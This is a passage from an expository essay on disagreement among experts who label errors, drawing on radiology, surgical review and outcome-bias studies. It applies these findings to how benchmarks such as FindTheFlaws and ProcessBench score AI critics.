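$$\text{lesion localisation fraction} = \frac{\text{lesions hit}}{\text{all lesions}}$$

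$$\text{non-lesion localisation fraction} = \frac{\text{marks that hit nothing}}{\text{number of scans}}$$

The first quantity is recall, and the second is the average number of false marks per scan, which can exceed 1. Researchers use this average instead of specificity because nobody can count all the places where a reader might have made a false mark but didn't. They calculate both quantities for the marks with the highest confidence, then gradually lower the confidence threshold and plot the results as a curve. LUNA16 condensed the curve into one score by averaging recall at seven false-mark rates, from one per eight scans to eight per scan.

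Every point on the curve depends on what counts as a hit. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) lists several rules based on centres. Under one, a mark is a hit if its centre lies inside the reference outline. Under another, its centre must be less than a set distance from the reference centre. Researchers can also require a minimum overlap between the two outlined areas, usually measured by the Jaccard coefficient, also called *intersection over union*, which here is the shared area divided by the total area covered.

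Suppose a set of scans contains 10 nodules, each 10 mm across, and a program makes 12 marks. Six are within 5 mm of the centre of a nodule, two are between 5 and 10 mm from the centres of two other nodules, and four are not near any nodule. LUNA16 accepted marks whose distance from the nodule's centre was within its radius, here 5 mm. *The FROC paradigm and visual search* suggests a looser limit for round nodules of one diameter, here 10 mm, which is the distance between the centres of two touching coins of the nodule's size.

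| Tolerance | Hits | False marks | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 mm | 6 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 10 mm | 8 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

Only two marks changed status, but F1 rose by 0.18. Under the stricter rule, each near miss counts as two errors, a missed nodule and a false mark.

Published results can change by similar amounts. *Hepatocellular Carcinoma Segmentation on MRI* tested a program that outlines liver tumours. Recall fell from 21.2% to 14.1% on one type of image and from 42.7% to 39.3% on another when the researchers required an intersection over union of at least 0.10, still a lenient standard, instead of counting any overlap as a match. For software that finds polyps in the bowel, *Sources of performance variability in deep learning-based polyp detection* (2022) found that rules based on a point inside the polyp gave higher scores than box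 overlap at most thresholds. *FROC Curves Without Arbitrary Scoring of Marks* calls the whole curve arbitrary because it depends on an arbitrary choice of radius.

The tolerance seems to matter much less when human readers look for compact targets such as nodules, because radiologists who agree that a nodule exists rarely disagree about where it is. Haygood, Ryan and colleagues (2013), in *On the choice of acceptance radius in free-response observer performance studies*, had 21 radiologists mark nodules on 80 chest X-rays, half of which contained one or more. At least 70% of marks fell within 10 pixels of the centre for small nodules and within 30 for large ones. The researchers inspected 72 marks less than 50 pixels from a centre, and only one lay outside the nodule's border. They recommend basing the acceptance radius on the larger nodules.

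Chest X-rays also show findings with less definite edges, such as fluid around the lungs. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), radiologists chose the most representative point of each of 520 findings, and the point fell inside an outline drawn by other radiologists 88.8% of the time. The spots that two AI models highlighted fell inside the outline 57.5% and 38.1% of the time.

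Such figures include some chance agreement, because a large box in a typical position will often overlap the right area by accident. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) tests for this by comparing each box with a copy of the same size in a different position, which is roughly how kappa accounts for chance in yes-or-no verdicts. In every version of the test, boxes based on radiologists' outlines matched those of a second group of radiologists better than the displaced copies did. The AI models' locations did not pass the test.

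A critic can also locate an error in text by chance. If one sentence in a 20-sentence answer is flawed, a critic that picks a sentence at random is marked correct 5% of the time. If the benchmark also accepts the sentences on either side, this rises to about 15%.

Distance is also a less reliable sign in text than in a scan that two marks refer to the same problem. Two marks a few millimetres apart on a lung probably refer to the same nodule. In the answer about back pain, a tolerance of one sentence would rightly match the false premise in sentence 2 with the dangerous dose in sentence 3, but it would also match the dose with an objection to the advice in sentence 4 about when to see a doctor, which is a different flaw. Benchmark builders therefore need to compare what the annotations say as well as where they are. Even for scans, *The FROC paradigm and visual search* advises against a rigid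 distance rule and suggests asking an independent radiologist about ambiguous marks.

### Different tumours in the same patient

Experts can also mark different places because the task allows more than one good answer. Clinical trials of cancer drugs often use a set of rules called RECIST to judge whether a patient's tumours are shrinking. A radiologist chooses up to five tumours on the first scan, at most two per organ, adds up their diameters, and tracks the same tumours on later scans.

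Iannessi and Beaumont (2023), in *Breaking down the RECIST 1.1 double read variability in lung trials*, compared the choices of paired radiologists in five lung cancer trials with 1,720 patients. Both authors work for the company whose software the radiologists used. The two radiologists disagreed about whether a patient had any disease in only 0.1% of cases, as expected in trials of advanced cancer. But among patients for whom both found measurable tumours, 43.5% had at least one tumour chosen by one radiologist in an organ where the other chose none. For 6.1%, the two radiologists chose tumours in entirely different organs.

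The radiologists probably chose different tumours more often than this, because the data recorded only the organ. Two radiologists who picked different tumours in the same lung would appear to agree. The two radiologists' total measurements for a patient differed by an average of 27% to 41%, depending on the trial, partly because they chose different tumours and partly because they measured the same ones differently.

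Some of these differences were disagreements about whether a tumour existed. In one patient, a radiologist measured a small spot in the liver that the other may have considered too doubtful to include. Many others were matters of preference, since RECIST leaves radiologists free to weigh a tumour's size against how clearly it shows up and what lies next to it. Radiologists also tended to measure different numbers of tumours. One averaged 1.6 per patient and another 2.7, although they did not read all the same patients. The choice of tumours can affect a trial's result if tumours in different organs respond differently to the drug.

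The same thing can happen when a benchmark asks experts to mark one flaw per answer. Suppose an answer contains four equally serious flaws, and two experts find all four but can each mark only one. If they choose at random, they will pick the same flaw only a quarter of the time. A critic that also finds all four but has to name one will match each expert just as rarely.

Asking experts to mark every flaw avoids most of this problem but takes longer. A rule such as marking the first error in a written solution narrows the choice. If neither suits the task, the benchmark's builder can show each expert the flaw the other chose and ask whether it is also a flaw. If both say yes, the benchmark should accept either flaw from a critic.

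## Expert judgments of whether a past decision was an error

An expert who judges a flaw that a colleague has already marked doesn't have to find it, which removes one source of disagreement. Doctors routinely make such judgments when they review cases that went badly or reports that a later reader disputed, but they still disagree a great deal about whether anyone made a mistake and how serious it was.

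### Scoring discrepancies that someone has already found

Many radiology departments hold discrepancy meetings, where radiologists review reports that a later reading or new information has called into question. *Interrater variation in scoring radiological discrepancies* (Mucci and colleagues, 2013) collected the scores from six of these meetings. Between 11 and 16 raters scored 161 events, and the mean kappa was 0.17. (With more than two raters, kappa compares the average pair's rate of agreement to the rate expected by chance.) The Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for radiology events and learning meetings* (2020) advises against scoring suspected errors at such meetings, but its reason is that scoring encourages blame and does not help people learn.

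Bender and colleagues (2012), in *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings*, tested the RADPEER scale in a similar way. They took 25 discrepant cases from a quality assurance database and removed the original reports and the radiologists' names. They gave 21 specialist radiologists the images, the reason for each examination and a description of the discrepancy.

RADPEER asks whether the first radiologist should have made the correct reading. The version in the American College of Radiology's *Radpeer Data Dictionary* has five scores, and the American College of Radiology's *RADPEER User Instructions* give examples of each kind of discrepancy:

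| Score | Meaning | Example of a missed finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reviewer agrees with the report | – |
| 2a | Understandable miss, unlikely to matter clinically | 7 mm lymph node on abdominal CT |
| 2b | Understandable miss, likely to matter | Subtle 1.5 cm mass in the tail of the pancreas |
| 3a | Radiologists should get this right most of the time, unlikely to matter | 3 cm thyroid mass on chest CT |
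| 3b | Radiologists should get this right most of the time, likely to matter | 1.5 cm adrenal mass in a patient with a lung mass |

The 21 radiologists used the older scale of 1 to 4, and their kappa was 0.11. Departments usually sent cases with a score of 3 or 4 for further review. Bender and colleagues therefore also checked whether the raters agreed on which cases scored 3 or 4, and kappa was only 0.20.

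In 20 of the 25 cases, the 21 raters were not unanimous on whether there had been a discrepancy. The low kappas are better evidence of disagreement than this count, because a group that large is rarely unanimous. If each rater independently had a 93% chance of agreeing that there was a discrepancy in each case, nearly four cases in five would still have at least one dissenter.

The scale leaves a lot to the rater's judgment. A small subdural haematoma (a bleed between the brain and its outer covering) on a brain CT is a 2b in the scale's examples if it lies around the tentorium, a membrane at the back of the skull, and a 3b if it lies elsewhere. Four of the seven examples of a 2b include the word "subtle", but a rater who already knows where the finding is may struggle to judge how hard it was to spot.

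Some raters may also be more willing than others to record a disagreement. O’Keeffe and colleagues cite a report that individual radiologists at one institution gave a score of 2 in 0% to 7.3% of their reviews. They were not all reviewing the same scans, but a range that wide suggests that their willingness differed a lot.

### Surgeons reviewing complications and deaths

Surgeons hold morbidity and mortality conferences to discuss patients who died or had complications. In *Anonymous group peer review in surgery morbidity and mortality conference* (2009), an average of 48.9 people anonymously rated each of 22 cases, and on average 50% of them saw a quality issue.

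The share of respondents who saw an issue varied around that average with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points across cases. It would have been about 50 points if respondents had agreed perfectly, with everyone seeing an issue in half the cases and nobody seeing one in the rest. A standard deviation of 23 points implies that two randomly chosen respondents would disagree about 39% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.2. This kappa is close to those from radiology, even though the surgical raters had discussed the cases as a group.

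Even when respondents identified an issue with a physician's care, 72% rated the care appropriate, 26% called it controversial and only 2% called it inappropriate. Residents, who are still in training, were more likely than senior surgeons to identify an issue, but less likely to rate the care controversial or inappropriate. Annotators asked to flag "problems" in an AI answer could differ in the same way if the benchmark's instructions don't specify how serious a problem has to be.

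Similarly, *Discrepancy review* reports that reviewers comparing scientific manuscripts with the studies' registered plans had low agreement on whether each departure or omission was negligible, minor or major. When neither document mentioned an item, some reviewers called the omission negligible, while others often called it minor. They may have understood the documents the same way and still chosen different labels.

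### Why two graders agreed so closely

These kappas are far below the 0.93 in *Second-Opinion Subspecialty Consultations in Musculoskeletal Radiology*, where two radiologists in specialist training graded the differences between first and second reports.

The number of raters does not directly explain this, because kappa is based on agreement between pairs of raters and need not fall as a group grows. But a large group is more likely to include people with unusual standards, and two trainees in the same specialty may have learned similar standards.

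The mix of cases also matters. Bender and colleagues used only discrepant cases, while the musculoskeletal graders compared all 2,326 pairs of reports, about three-quarters of which had no clinically important difference. Including pairs that plainly match can raise kappa. Suppose two graders judge whether each of 1,000 pairs of reports contains an important difference. Both say no for 700 pairs that plainly match, and they disagree about 72 of the other 300.

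| Pairs included | Both say important | Only one does | Neither does | Kappa |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The 300 with some discrepancy | 204 | 72 | 24 | 0.25 |
| All 1,000 | 204 | 72 | 724 | 0.80 |

The graders made the same judgments in both rows. If the researchers had kept only the discrepant pairs, they would have concluded that the graders agreed poorly.

Case mix probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The 0.93 is a weighted kappa on a five-point scale, which gives partial credit when two scores are close, so the figures are not fully comparable. If it were a kappa for a yes-or-no question about importance, the graders' positive agreement would have been about 95%.

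The remaining difference is what the graders were asked to judge. The musculoskeletal graders only had to compare two written reports, not decide whether a competent radiologist should have seen the finding. Kappa was 0.67 in *Subspecialty Second-Opinion in Multiple Myeloma CT*, where the two specialists had more to disagree about because they read the scans themselves before scoring the discrepancies.

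Reviews of medical records also suggest that people agree more about what happened than about whether somebody should have prevented it. *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* examined records of patients who died in hospital. Reviewers had good agreement on whether medical care had harmed the patient but only fair agreement on whether the harm was preventable.

In *Peer review of the quality of care* (1997), pairs of geriatricians and nurse practitioners reviewed the records of 180 frail older adults. Reliability was above 0.40 for five measures of how the patients fared, but for none of the measures of how well staff had managed their care. Some reviewers were consistently harsher than others, and geriatricians and nurse practitioners differed systematically. Reviewers also had trouble telling better care from worse, which correcting for their harshness would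 not fix.

Benchmark builders can therefore expect experts to agree more on whether a sentence contradicts the patient's record than on whether it contains a serious error. They should report agreement on severity separately, because a single kappa for the whole annotation task could hide this difference.

### Looking at old mammograms after a cancer diagnosis

Case reviewers usually know how the case ended. In *Previous Mammograms in Patients with Impalpable Breast-Carcinoma*, Harvey and colleagues (1993) examined how this knowledge affects what radiologists see. They collected earlier mammograms from 73 women whose cancer showed up on a later one. Reviewers who did not know about the cancer saw signs of it in 30 women (41%). Reviewers who knew, and had the later mammogram for comparison, thought signs were visible in another 25, for a total of 55 (75%).

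Some of the extra 25 may have been real signs of cancer, since the later mammogram showed the reviewers where to look. Most were only asymmetric densities, areas where one breast looks denser than the other. Harvey and colleagues therefore warn that overlooking them was not necessarily an error. The comparison also does not measure how often reviewers would have thought they saw signs of cancer in healthy women if someone had wrongly told them that the women later developed it.

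Other researchers varied what the reviewers knew in smaller steps, using *interval cancers*, which are found between screening rounds in women whose last screening mammogram was read as negative. *A True Screening Environment for Review of Interval Breast Cancers* (Gordon, Borugian and Warren-Burhenne, 2006) compared an ordinary review, in which radiologists knew they were taking part, with one that slipped old films into their daily work. *Radiological review of interval cancers in Stockholm* (McCann, 1999) summarises a study that compared cancer cases shown on their own with the same cases mixed among mostly normal films. *Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers* (Hofvind and colleagues, 2005) compared blinded and informed review in Norway.

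| Study | Conditions of the review | Cancers classed as missed |
|---|---|---:|
| Gordon and colleagues | Hidden in daily work | 3 of 21 (14%) |
| | Mixed with normal films, readers aware of the review | 6 of 21 (29%) |
| McCann | Mixed with mostly normal films | 12–15% of 59 |
| | Cancer cases only | 25–27% of 59 |
| Hofvind and colleagues | Blinded, one reader at a time | 46 of 231 (20%) |
| | Informed, one reader at a time | 83 of 231 (36%) |

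In all three studies, the rate of "missed" cancers was roughly twice as high when reviewers had more reason to expect one. The difference in the smallest study, 3 cases against 6, could easily be chance, but the two larger studies found a similar difference.

The Stockholm readers did not have the later films, so they had to locate the cancer themselves. When readers from one screening unit saw only cancer cases, knowing that something was there made them more willing to mark a spot, but they picked the wrong area or the wrong breast almost as often as the right place.

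The rule for combining opinions had an even larger effect in Norway. When at least four of the six radiologists had to rate a film "probably benign" or more suspicious, 39 of the 231 cancers (16.8%) counted as missed. Raising the required rating to "probably malignant" reduced that number to 3 (1.3%).

The Royal College of Radiologists counts a missed finding as an error if most radiologists could reasonably have been expected to see it. Reviewers usually have to guess what most radiologists would have seen, but researchers can measure it by giving the scan to a group of radiologists who don't know the outcome.

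Semelka, Ryan and colleagues (2010), in *Objective Determination of Standard of Care*, used a CT scan from a settled lawsuit. Four expert witnesses for the plaintiff had identified three findings that the original radiologist did not report: fractures of two vertebrae and a 1 mm widening of the joints beside one of them. The researchers sent 31 radiologists this scan and five others, without mentioning the lawsuit. Nineteen (61%) found one of the fractures, but nobody found the other fracture or the widened joints. Only one of the three omissions would be an error by the Royal College's definition.

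The 31 radiologists do not seem to have been careless. HealthDay's *Blinded Radiologists, Expert Witnesses Differ in Conclusions* reports that 30 of them identified every finding on another trauma scan in the set. Hindsight could explain the witnesses' opinions, but so could the fact that one side in the lawsuit was paying them.

### How a bad outcome changes judgments of the same care

A reviewer can learn something useful about an earlier mammogram from a later one. Knowing a patient's outcome can also change how reviewers judge a doctor's decision, even when they already know everything the doctor knew. Psychologists call this *outcome bias*. *Hindsight bias* is the related tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was.

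Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 anaesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 cases in which a patient had been injured. For each case they wrote a second version that was identical except for the severity of the injury. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when they changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when they did the reverse. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 cases.

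Since every patient in that experiment was injured, it cannot show how the reviewers would have rated the care without knowing the outcome. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, included that comparison. They randomly assigned 191 Dutch doctors to versions of four cases with a bad outcome, a good outcome or none. The table gives the share who rated the care adequate in three of them:

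| Case | Bad outcome | No outcome given | Good outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Abdominal pain | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain | 5% | 8% | 24% |

The researchers chose the cases to range from excellent to poor care. The abdominal pain case was meant to show good care, and most doctors approved of it unless they read that the patient did badly. The chest pain case was meant to show poor care, and the main effect was that a good outcome made some doctors more lenient. In the fourth case, a headache with excellent care, the outcome made no significant difference. Knowing the outcome can therefore lead reviewers to excuse bad decisions as well as condemn reasonable ones, and it may matter least when the care is plainly excellent.

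Outcomes also affect how many faults reviewers write down. Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, gave 62 supervisors of trainee doctors six cases in which the trainee failed to consider a second plausible diagnosis. In one version of each case the patient recovered, and in the other the overlooked diagnosis was correct and the patient came to harm. The average score was 6.26 out of 10 after a recovery and 5.25 after harm, where 6 is a pass.

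The supervisors made more criticisms after a bad outcome, an average of 2.35 against 1.80. About 97% of their feedback concerned the trainee's process, which was the same in both versions, so a reader would have little sign that the outcome had influenced it. When the supervisors scored the trainee again after writing the feedback, their scores did not change significantly. Van Sassen and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Zwaan and colleagues, in which physicians identified twice as many errors in an ambiguous case when the diagnosis turned out to be wrong.

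Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome may not be enough. In experiments by Baron and Hershey (1988), people rated decisions more favourably when the outcome was good, even though those asked felt that outcomes should not count. PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, recommends hiding the outcome from people who classify diagnostic mistakes and giving them a structured way to assess the process of care.

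### Annotators who have the answer key

For an annotator checking an AI-written solution, the answer key plays a similar role to the patient's outcome, but it can be stronger evidence of an error. A patient can do badly after excellent care, whereas a solution with a wrong final answer must contain a mistake, provided the key is right. An annotator who knows the answer is wrong will search harder and may find a real flaw they would otherwise have missed.

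The key helps less with locating the flaw. An annotator who knows that a solution is wrong may blame a valid step that looks suspicious, as some of the Stockholm readers chose the wrong breast. A solution can also reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning, because two errors cancel out or a guess happens to be right, and an annotator who knows the answer is correct may read it too leniently.

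This could distort a comparison between critics. Suppose 100 solutions contain the same poorly justified step, which leads to a wrong final answer in 50 of them and a right one in the other 50. If annotators with the answer key reacted as the Dutch doctors did to the abdominal pain case, they would flag the step in 28 (56%) of the solutions with wrong answers and 6 (12%) of those with right ones.

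| Critic | Flags | Matching flags | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flags the step every time | 100 | 34 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Flags the step only when the final answer is wrong | 50 | 28 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

The step is equally good or bad in all 100 solutions, so a critic that judges the reasoning should rate it the same each time. But a critic scores better against these labels if it works out the final answer and objects whenever the solution got it wrong. Annotators might react less strongly than the doctors did, especially in mathematics, where they can often check a step directly. The risk seems greater for medical advice or research plans, where people can often disagree about whether a step was reasonable.

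A shared answer key can also make agreement look better than it is. *From risk classification to clinical action* describes a benchmark of AI advice on preventing foot ulcers in people with diabetes. Five experts first decided independently which kind of referral each of 20 patients needed. They were unanimous on 11, with a kappa of about 0.57, and resolved their differences before fixing the answer key. Two blinded reviewers then scored 100 AI outputs against it and agreed on every referral judgment, for a kappa of 1.

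The perfect kappa shows that the scoring was consistent, but the experts' 0.57 is a better indication of how uncertain the correct referral was. Even with a key, the two reviewers gave exactly the same score in only 60 of the 100 cases when they scored how much of the required information each answer covered.

Benchmark builders can have annotators mark flaws before seeing the answer key and record any changes afterwards, as with a draft critique. Hofvind and colleagues recommend a similar combination of blinded and informed review of mammograms to help radiologists learn. If a critic has to work without the key, the labels annotators made before seeing it give a fairer comparison with human experts.

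## Disagreement in benchmarks that score AI critics

Few AI benchmarks include enough detail to show how much their experts agreed, but HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, and FindTheFlaws both do. Recchia and colleagues built FindTheFlaws in early 2025 from five datasets of long answers on subjects ranging from surgery and law to programming, and published counts of how often their reviewers flagged the same sentences.

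### Surgical arguments read by two clinicians

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote arguments about 55 surgery questions from a medical textbook. Each question had two possible answers and each model argued for both, so half of the 220 arguments defended the wrong one. A surgical resident and a British general practitioner then noted every sentence that seemed untrue, misleading, illogical or otherwise seriously wrong. They worked independently except on five questions, where the resident could see the general practitioner's conclusions.

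Of the 2,383 sentences, both clinicians passed 1,306, both flagged 598, and only one flagged the remaining 479. Their raw agreement was therefore 79.9%, and their positive agreement was

$$\frac{2 \times 598}{2 \times 598 + 479} = 71.4\%$$

This is close to the 68% for the radiologists who marked lung nodules without seeing each other's marks. Both clinicians flagged 55.5% of the 1,077 sentences that at least one of them flagged.

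The reported kappa of 0.577 weakly suggests that the clinicians disagreed mostly because one was stricter or more thorough, not because they overlooked different flaws at random. If each clinician had made half of the 479 flags that only one of them made, kappa would have been 0.56. The reported value is almost the highest that these counts allow, and it would mean that one clinician made nearly all of those flags, flagging about 45% of sentences while the other flagged about 25%. However, a small difference in which sentences entered the calculation could also explain the gap between 0.56 and 0.577.

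Agreement was somewhat higher for Lojban, an invented language with a formally defined grammar. Two experienced speakers gave the same verdict on 84.1% of sentences, with a kappa of 0.658. Some disputes still had no clear answer. One reviewer objected to 18 of the 48 questions because both sentence options broke certain rules. The other replied that Lojban speakers disagree about whether breaking those rules makes a sentence ungrammatical.

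The similar figure for law, 80.3%, measures something different. Three lawyers read each sentence, and Recchia and colleagues counted two flags as agreement that the sentence was flawed, but two passes were not enough to count as agreement that it was sound. Kappa between pairs of lawyers was only 0.51 to 0.53.

### What happens to scores when disputed sentences are dropped

Recchia and colleagues score critics only on sentences where the reviewers agreed. In the surgery set, that removes the 479 disputed sentences, a fifth of the total. This is reasonable, since nobody knows the right label for those sentences, but it means the score doesn't measure how critics perform on them.

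Scores go up when a benchmark leaves out the sentences its annotators disagreed on. For 20 of the surgical arguments, three more clinicians reviewed the same 204 sentences as the original two. The original two had agreed on 168 of them (82.4%), and the majority verdict of the new three matched 91.1% of those 168. Some of the improvement may come from using three votes instead of one, but some comes from leaving out sentences that clinicians find hard to judge.

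In the earlier example, experts A and B disagree on 140 of their 1,000 sentences. If researchers drop those 140, the remaining labels contain only 10 mistakes, and a perfect critic's F1 rises from 0.80 to 0.96. But dropping them also removes 64 of the 200 real flaws from the test, all those that only one expert caught. Like the disputed nodules that LUNA16 left unscored, these are probably the harder ones, so an ordinary critic will look better than it is.

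Second, the score no longer depends on how a critic handles disputed sentences. A critic that flags all 479 gets the same score as an otherwise identical critic that flags none, although users would notice a large difference. OpenAI's o3-mini, one of the strongest models tested in early 2025, flagged about 85% of the flawed surgical sentences and 6% of the sound ones, so about 87% of its scored flags were right. If it also flagged half of the disputed sentences, its true precision could be anywhere from 61%, if all those extra flags were wrong, to 91%, if they were all right. Benchmark builders can at least report how many disputed sentences each critic flagged.

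An F1 score also depends on which verdict counts as positive. Recchia and colleagues treat "correct" as the positive class, which gives the three extra clinicians an F1 of 0.94. With flaws as the positive class, as in the rest of this discussion, the same verdicts give 0.82. The clinicians flagged 46 sentences, including 35 of the 39 that both original reviewers had flagged. The lower figure is a better measure of their ability to find flaws, because most of the sentences were sound and easy to mark correct.

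### Exam questions where clinicians contradicted the answer key

Another dataset uses 319 multiple-choice questions from a collection of US medical exam questions. Recchia and colleagues chose them so that GPT-4 had answered 80% wrong according to the answer key. Two clinicians each picked their own answer and reviewed GPT-4's long explanation of its choice. They did not have the key but could look things up, and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question.

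For 97 questions (30%), neither clinician chose the answer given in the key. The clinicians or the key may have been wrong, or British and American practice may differ. The researchers labelled these questions "unreliable" and reported scores only for the other 222.

The published agreement rates allow a finer breakdown. The clinicians chose the same answer on 60.8% of all 319 questions, but on only 51.8% of the 222 "reliable" ones, which implies the following counts:

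| The two clinicians' answers | Questions | Used for scoring |
|---|---:|---|
| Both chose the keyed answer | 115 | Yes |
| Only one chose the keyed answer | 107 | Yes |
| Both chose the same other answer | 79 | No |
| They chose different answers, neither keyed | 18 | No |

The rule therefore keeps 107 questions on which the clinicians contradicted each other and drops 79 on which they agreed with each other. This is defensible because a clinician also wrote the key, so at least two of the three clinicians support the answer to every kept question. But the rule provides no way to detect a wrong key.

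When both clinicians rejected the key's answer, they picked the same one of the four alternatives 81% of the time. Independent mistakes would not match that often. The agreement could come from a faulty key or a difference in national practice. It could also come from GPT-4's explanation, which both clinicians could see and which usually supported an answer that the key marked wrong.

There is some evidence that GPT-4's explanations swayed at least one clinician. For the last 170 questions, Recchia and colleagues told the reviewers that the model got only 20% of them right. After this warning, the clinician who reviewed every question agreed with the model less often (57.6% of the time, down from 69.1%) and with the key more often (57.6%, up from 45.6%). The nine clinicians who shared the second reviewer's role barely changed, agreeing with the model 53.7% of the time before the warning and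 54.1% after.

This was not a randomised experiment, and the shift in one reviewer's answers could be partly luck (p = 0.037). But if the later questions had been easier, the other nine reviewers should have improved too. Most likely, that reviewer had been trusting the model and became more sceptical. Benchmark builders should report what they told annotators about the system under review, since one sentence of background may change the labels.

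### Recognising a flawed answer and naming the flaw

Recchia and colleagues also gave experts the same tasks as the AI critics. In the medical exam set, an outside clinician judged whether GPT-4's answer was correct and described any error. In one of the programming tasks, annotators judged arguments about whether a Python program solved its problem. One annotator's verdicts usually served as the reference, and the other's as the human baseline.

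| Expert baseline | Verdict correct | Flawed items recognised | Same error named |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Medical exam answers | 0.577 | 0.444 | 0.344 |
| Arguments about Python programs | 0.922 | 0.916 | 0.596 |

The middle column is the fairer comparison with the last because the first includes sound items, which have no error to name. The two groups had different difficulties. The clinicians mostly failed to notice that anything was wrong, passing 89 of the 160 flawed answers. Someone who rejected every answer unread would have been right 72% of the time. The programmers recognised 92% of the faulty arguments but gave the same error as the reference for only 60%.

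An argument can contain several errors, so a low score for naming the error does not necessarily mean the expert was wrong. A Claude model judged whether each pair of descriptions matched, and its mistakes also affect the score.

Two programmers gave the same verdict on 96.6% of 648 programs (kappa 0.93), and they had to support each verdict with test cases that the program passed or failed. Prose about the same programs can't be run, and their agreement was much lower when they had to find faults in it.

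Agreement between annotators was lowest, at 0.264, for arguments that reached the right conclusion about a program through faulty reasoning. This is partly because of how the researchers built the comparison. In most cases only one annotator had found a flaw, so that annotator's comment became the reference and the other annotator supplied the baseline. The other annotator often had no error to report, and so could not match the reference.

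Two of the published "expert baselines" come from a language model rather than people. Recchia and colleagues had no additional experts for a set of university-level theorem problems and a set of graduate-level science questions. They instead gave a language model both the correct and the flawed solution, asked it to describe the first error, and compared its description with the one on record. The model's description matched the solution authors' on 92.6% of the theorem problems and 73.8% of the science questions. The paper's text identifies the model as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but a figure caption identifies it as o3-mini. The remaining baselines come from people, with a majority of three clinicians for surgery and single experts for the others.

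Models still did well against the human baselines. In the medical exam set, o3-mini's verdict was right 84% of the time, and it named the recorded error in 66% of flawed answers, about twice the clinicians' rate. o3-mini may have had better medical knowledge, but it may also have been better than the mostly British-based doctors at predicting the answer key to an American exam. We can't tell these explanations apart using the labels, because every "reliable" label follows the key.

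### Agreeing on the first wrong step

Many benchmarks test whether a critic can find the first wrong step in a solution, because it is hard to judge later steps that build on a mistake. Experts agree on which step is the first wrong one much less often than they agree on whether the solution contains a mistake.

The crowd workers in *How2Everything* agreed on whether there was a critical failure with an alpha of 0.593, but on where the first one was with an alpha of only 0.307. In early pilots, alpha for whether there was a critical failure was 0.273, because many annotators either called every departure from the reference instructions critical or missed indisputable failures in text that read smoothly. The researchers then improved the training materials and kept only the three workers who understood the task best, who probably agree more than three typical annotators would.

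Specialists also have trouble agreeing on where an error is. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) collected AI-written solutions to difficult physics questions. In a pilot, six annotators independently marked 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 85.9% on whether the solution contained an error. They agreed on the exact step only 43.4% of the time, or 64.3% if neighbouring steps counted as a match.

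Exploratory reasoning, in which a solver tries an approach and then abandons it, caused the most disagreement. Yeadon and colleagues decided to count false claims made while exploring as errors, but not correct calculations that lead nowhere.

For the main study, physicists labelled 174 solutions and a pair of language models labelled all 237 by debating each other. On the solutions that both labelled, the physicists and the models agreed 79.3% of the time about whether there was an error. When both named a wrong step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% expected by chance. If one side's labels were used as the reference, a critic as good as the other side would probably be marked correct on the step only about half the time on these solutions.

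The labels are least certain for the 24 solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. Labels matter most for these solutions because a critic cannot detect the flaw by checking the answer. The lead author decided the label for 16 of the 24, compared with 42 of all 237 solutions. The researchers also closely reviewed 99 questions and found that 16 had a published reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible.

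### Solutions discarded because experts disagreed

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) dealt with disagreement by adding annotators. Three experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics looked for the first wrong step in each AI-written solution. If they disagreed, a fourth joined, and then a fifth if needed, until three gave the same answer. The experts had been hesitant when unsure how to solve a problem, so the researchers also gave them the reference solutions.

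The table gives the share of solutions in the finished benchmark on which the first three experts agreed:

| Problems | Flawed solutions | Sound solutions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Grade school (GSM8K) | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| Competition (MATH) | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| Olympiad (OlympiadBench) | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Olympiad (Omni-MATH) | 47.8% | 80.1% |

The standard for agreement differs between the two columns because experts who think a solution is flawed also have to pick the same step, while those who think it is sound have only one answer to give. Agreement falls in both columns as the problems get harder.

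These percentages leave out the worst disagreements, because Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions they had annotated, nearly all because no three of the five experts agreed. Across the four sources, the first three experts agreed on 66% of the 3,400 solutions in the benchmark. Including the discarded solutions lowers that figure to about 46%.

Most of the five experts probably thought each discarded solution was flawed. If three had judged it sound, the researchers would have kept it with that label, so at least three must have found an error without agreeing on which step was wrong. The benchmark lost roughly 1,400 solutions this way. Keeping them to test only whether critics can tell that a solution contains an error would have made better use of the experts' time and included more of the errors that are hard to locate.

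The same filter can make a published agreement figure meaningless. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) tests whether critics can find the step that caused an AI agent to fail at a task. Three annotators chose a step for each failed attempt, and the benchmark keeps only the 86 attempts where at least two of them agreed. The researchers calculated the reported kappa of 0.91 for one part of the benchmark after removing the other attempts.

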